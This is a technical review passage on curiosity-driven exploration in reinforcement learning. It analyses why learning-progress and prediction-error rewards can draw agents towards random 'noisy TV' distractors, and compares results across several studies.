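### How learning progress paid for noise

The learning-progress agent did much better than the raw-error agent but worse than random exploration. Its average final error was 2.939, compared with 2.348 for random exploration. With five seeds, this gap is only about two standard errors, so it could be partly luck. But four of the five random runs ended with a lower error than every learning-progress run.

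Schmidhuber's 1991 reward was the change in a separate network's estimate of the model's error. The version in *Curiosity-Critic* instead measures the model's error on an observation, trains the model on that same observation for one step, and measures the error on it again. Write $x_t$ for the observed pattern, $\hat{x}_t$ for the prediction before training and $\hat{x}'_t$ for the prediction afterwards. The reward is

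$$r_t = \|\hat{x}_t-x_t\| - \|\hat{x}'_t-x_t\|$$

A model usually does better on an example it has just trained on, even when the example is pure noise. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, and each training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the outcome. If the coin lands heads, the prediction rises to 0.55 and the error on that flip falls from 0.50 to 0.45. An agent rewarded for this drop in error gets 0.05, and it would have received the same reward for tails.

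The model is no better at predicting coins than before. On the next flip, its error will be 0.45 if the coin lands heads and 0.55 if it lands tails, so the expected error is still 0.50. But the agent will again earn an average reward of 0.05 on that flip and on every later one.

More generally, if each training step moves the prediction a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the outcome, then

$$r_t = \alpha\,\|\hat{x}_t-x_t\|$$

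which is just the raw prediction error multiplied by a constant. The experiment divides every reward by a running estimate of its spread, so even the constant would make no difference. The learning-progress agent would then behave like the raw-error agent.

It did not, because in the actual world model all the cells share one network and the training method adjusts its step sizes according to recent experience, so the error doesn't shrink by a fixed fraction each time. The formula still explains why the reward on noise doesn't average out to zero. The derivation in *Curiosity-Critic* assumes that a training step leaves the error on noisy transitions unchanged on average, which is true of fresh observations but not of the one the model has just trained on.

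The experiment also sets negative rewards to zero, which adds to the problem as it did in cybertronai's reconstruction.

*Curiosity-Critic* attributes the agent's poor result to the variability of a one-step measurement, which can show a large improvement in any cell. This explanation fits the agent's scattered movements. Early in training it spent only 14.6% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 32.2% later. Its average error first fell below 3.0 at step 34,400, just before the run ended, so it was probably still improving and might have caught up with random exploration in a longer run.

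Hou and colleagues' learning-progress reward avoids the main mistake by measuring the model's current error on an observation before the model trains on it. It compares this error with the error expected from the previous model. On pure noise, the two are equal on average once both networks have settled. In five runs of their version of the digit test, the reward fell to zero for both random and predictable pairs after about 150 training steps. The reward that subtracts predicted noise took about 400 steps to do so, and was higher for the random pairs until then.

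The grid result is therefore evidence against one way of measuring progress, not against rewarding progress in general. Random exploration was also unusually hard to beat because the grid has no walls and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell, so a wandering agent soon finds it. *Curiosity-Critic* acknowledges that wandering would probably do much worse in a maze with long corridors.

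### When the same noise costs more or less

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested curiosity rewards on a *model-based* agent, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on short sequences generated by that model. They compared their own reward with six others, including ICM and RND, using five seeds and no task reward. In the noisy environments, the agent's actions triggered a random distractor in its observations.

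In three MiniGrid tasks, the distractor reduced ICM's successes to almost zero. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to learn to walk before it can explore a maze, ICM stalled at or near its initial coverage, although without the distractor it had roughly matched an ensemble agent. In a nine-button puzzle where each press toggles a button and its neighbours, ICM's coverage fell only moderately.

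RND shows a similar contrast. It had almost no successes in the noisy MiniGrid tasks but kept most of its coverage in the noisy puzzle. One possible reason is that nearly every button press in the puzzle produces a new arrangement, so an agent distracted part of the time still finds many of them. Opening a locked door takes a longer sequence of correct actions, which an interruption can easily spoil. Joseph and colleagues measured successes and coverage, which show how much the distractor hurt performance. Without a count of how often each agent set off the distractor, we can't tell whether ICM was less attracted to it in the puzzle or whether the attraction just did less harm to its performance there.

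They also had no agent without curiosity for comparison. The ensemble agents partly make up for this in MiniGrid, where they still solved tasks with the distractor present, so the noise hadn't made those tasks impossible.

The new reward in *CIG* starts from ensemble disagreement and subtracts what earlier steps in the same imagined sequence would already reveal. Joseph and colleagues write that both this and the ordinary ensemble reward are "immune to the distractor by construction", because all the models should eventually agree on the average outcome of a random event. Models with enough data do agree, but models with limited data can disagree for a long time.

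In their own results, the ordinary ensemble agent lost coverage in AntMaze when they added the distractor. An ensemble agent also lost a third of its coverage in MountainCar, and another had trouble with the television in Mario. These losses may have causes other than attraction to the distractor, but they don't fit the claim that ensembles are immune to it. As with RND in 2018, the claim about how the method behaves came from an argument about what it should do with enough training.

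### From planted distractors to ordinary environments

The planted distractors in these experiments are much more attractive than most randomness an agent would meet elsewhere. Many are available at the press of a button, and their random content often fills half or all of the observation. The agent can usually trigger them repeatedly without risk. By contrast, an enemy that moves unpredictably in a game may change only a few pixels, and standing next to it may end the episode.

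The grid in *Curiosity-Critic* shows how much the amount of noise matters. The error on a random pattern, 7.07, is about as large as an untrained model's error on a learnable cell, so a noisy cell is about as rewarding on every visit as a new cell is on the first. If only 20 of the 200 pixels in each noisy cell were random and the rest fixed, the lowest possible average error there would be about $0.5\sqrt{20} \approx 2.24$. An agent seeking raw error would then have reason to prefer the learnable cells until their error fell below 2.24, which is slightly lower than the error random exploration reached in the actual experiment. The agent might still end up in the noise, but it would have learned a good deal first.

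Most of these tests also left out task reward, so they are better tests of curiosity alone than of an agent that also has a task. Task reward doesn't always protect an agent, though. When Hou and colleagues added random photographs to the idle action in Space Invaders, an agent with a reward based on differences between states lost its entire score, even though it was also receiving points from the game. (The caption to these results gives 128 random seeds, far more than in their other tests.) An agent that always idled would score zero, so this one may have been watching the photographs. But it was not a prediction-error agent, and the learning-progress agent it was compared with lost only 3.9% of its score.

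There is much less evidence from environments where researchers did not add a television as a distractor. In Montezuma's Revenge, the trap arose from randomness that researchers had added for another purpose. In Bank Heist, it arose without added randomness, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues chose the game because they had already seen the behaviour on video. Their result therefore shows that such traps exist, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

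They also imagine a curious warehouse robot that stops to watch another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. The problem could plausibly arise this way outside a game, but the other robot's movements aren't random, and an agent with a good enough model might learn to predict them. None of these four studies measured how often curious agents get stuck in ordinary environments, which would require choosing a set of unmodified environments in advance and recording where the agents spend their time.
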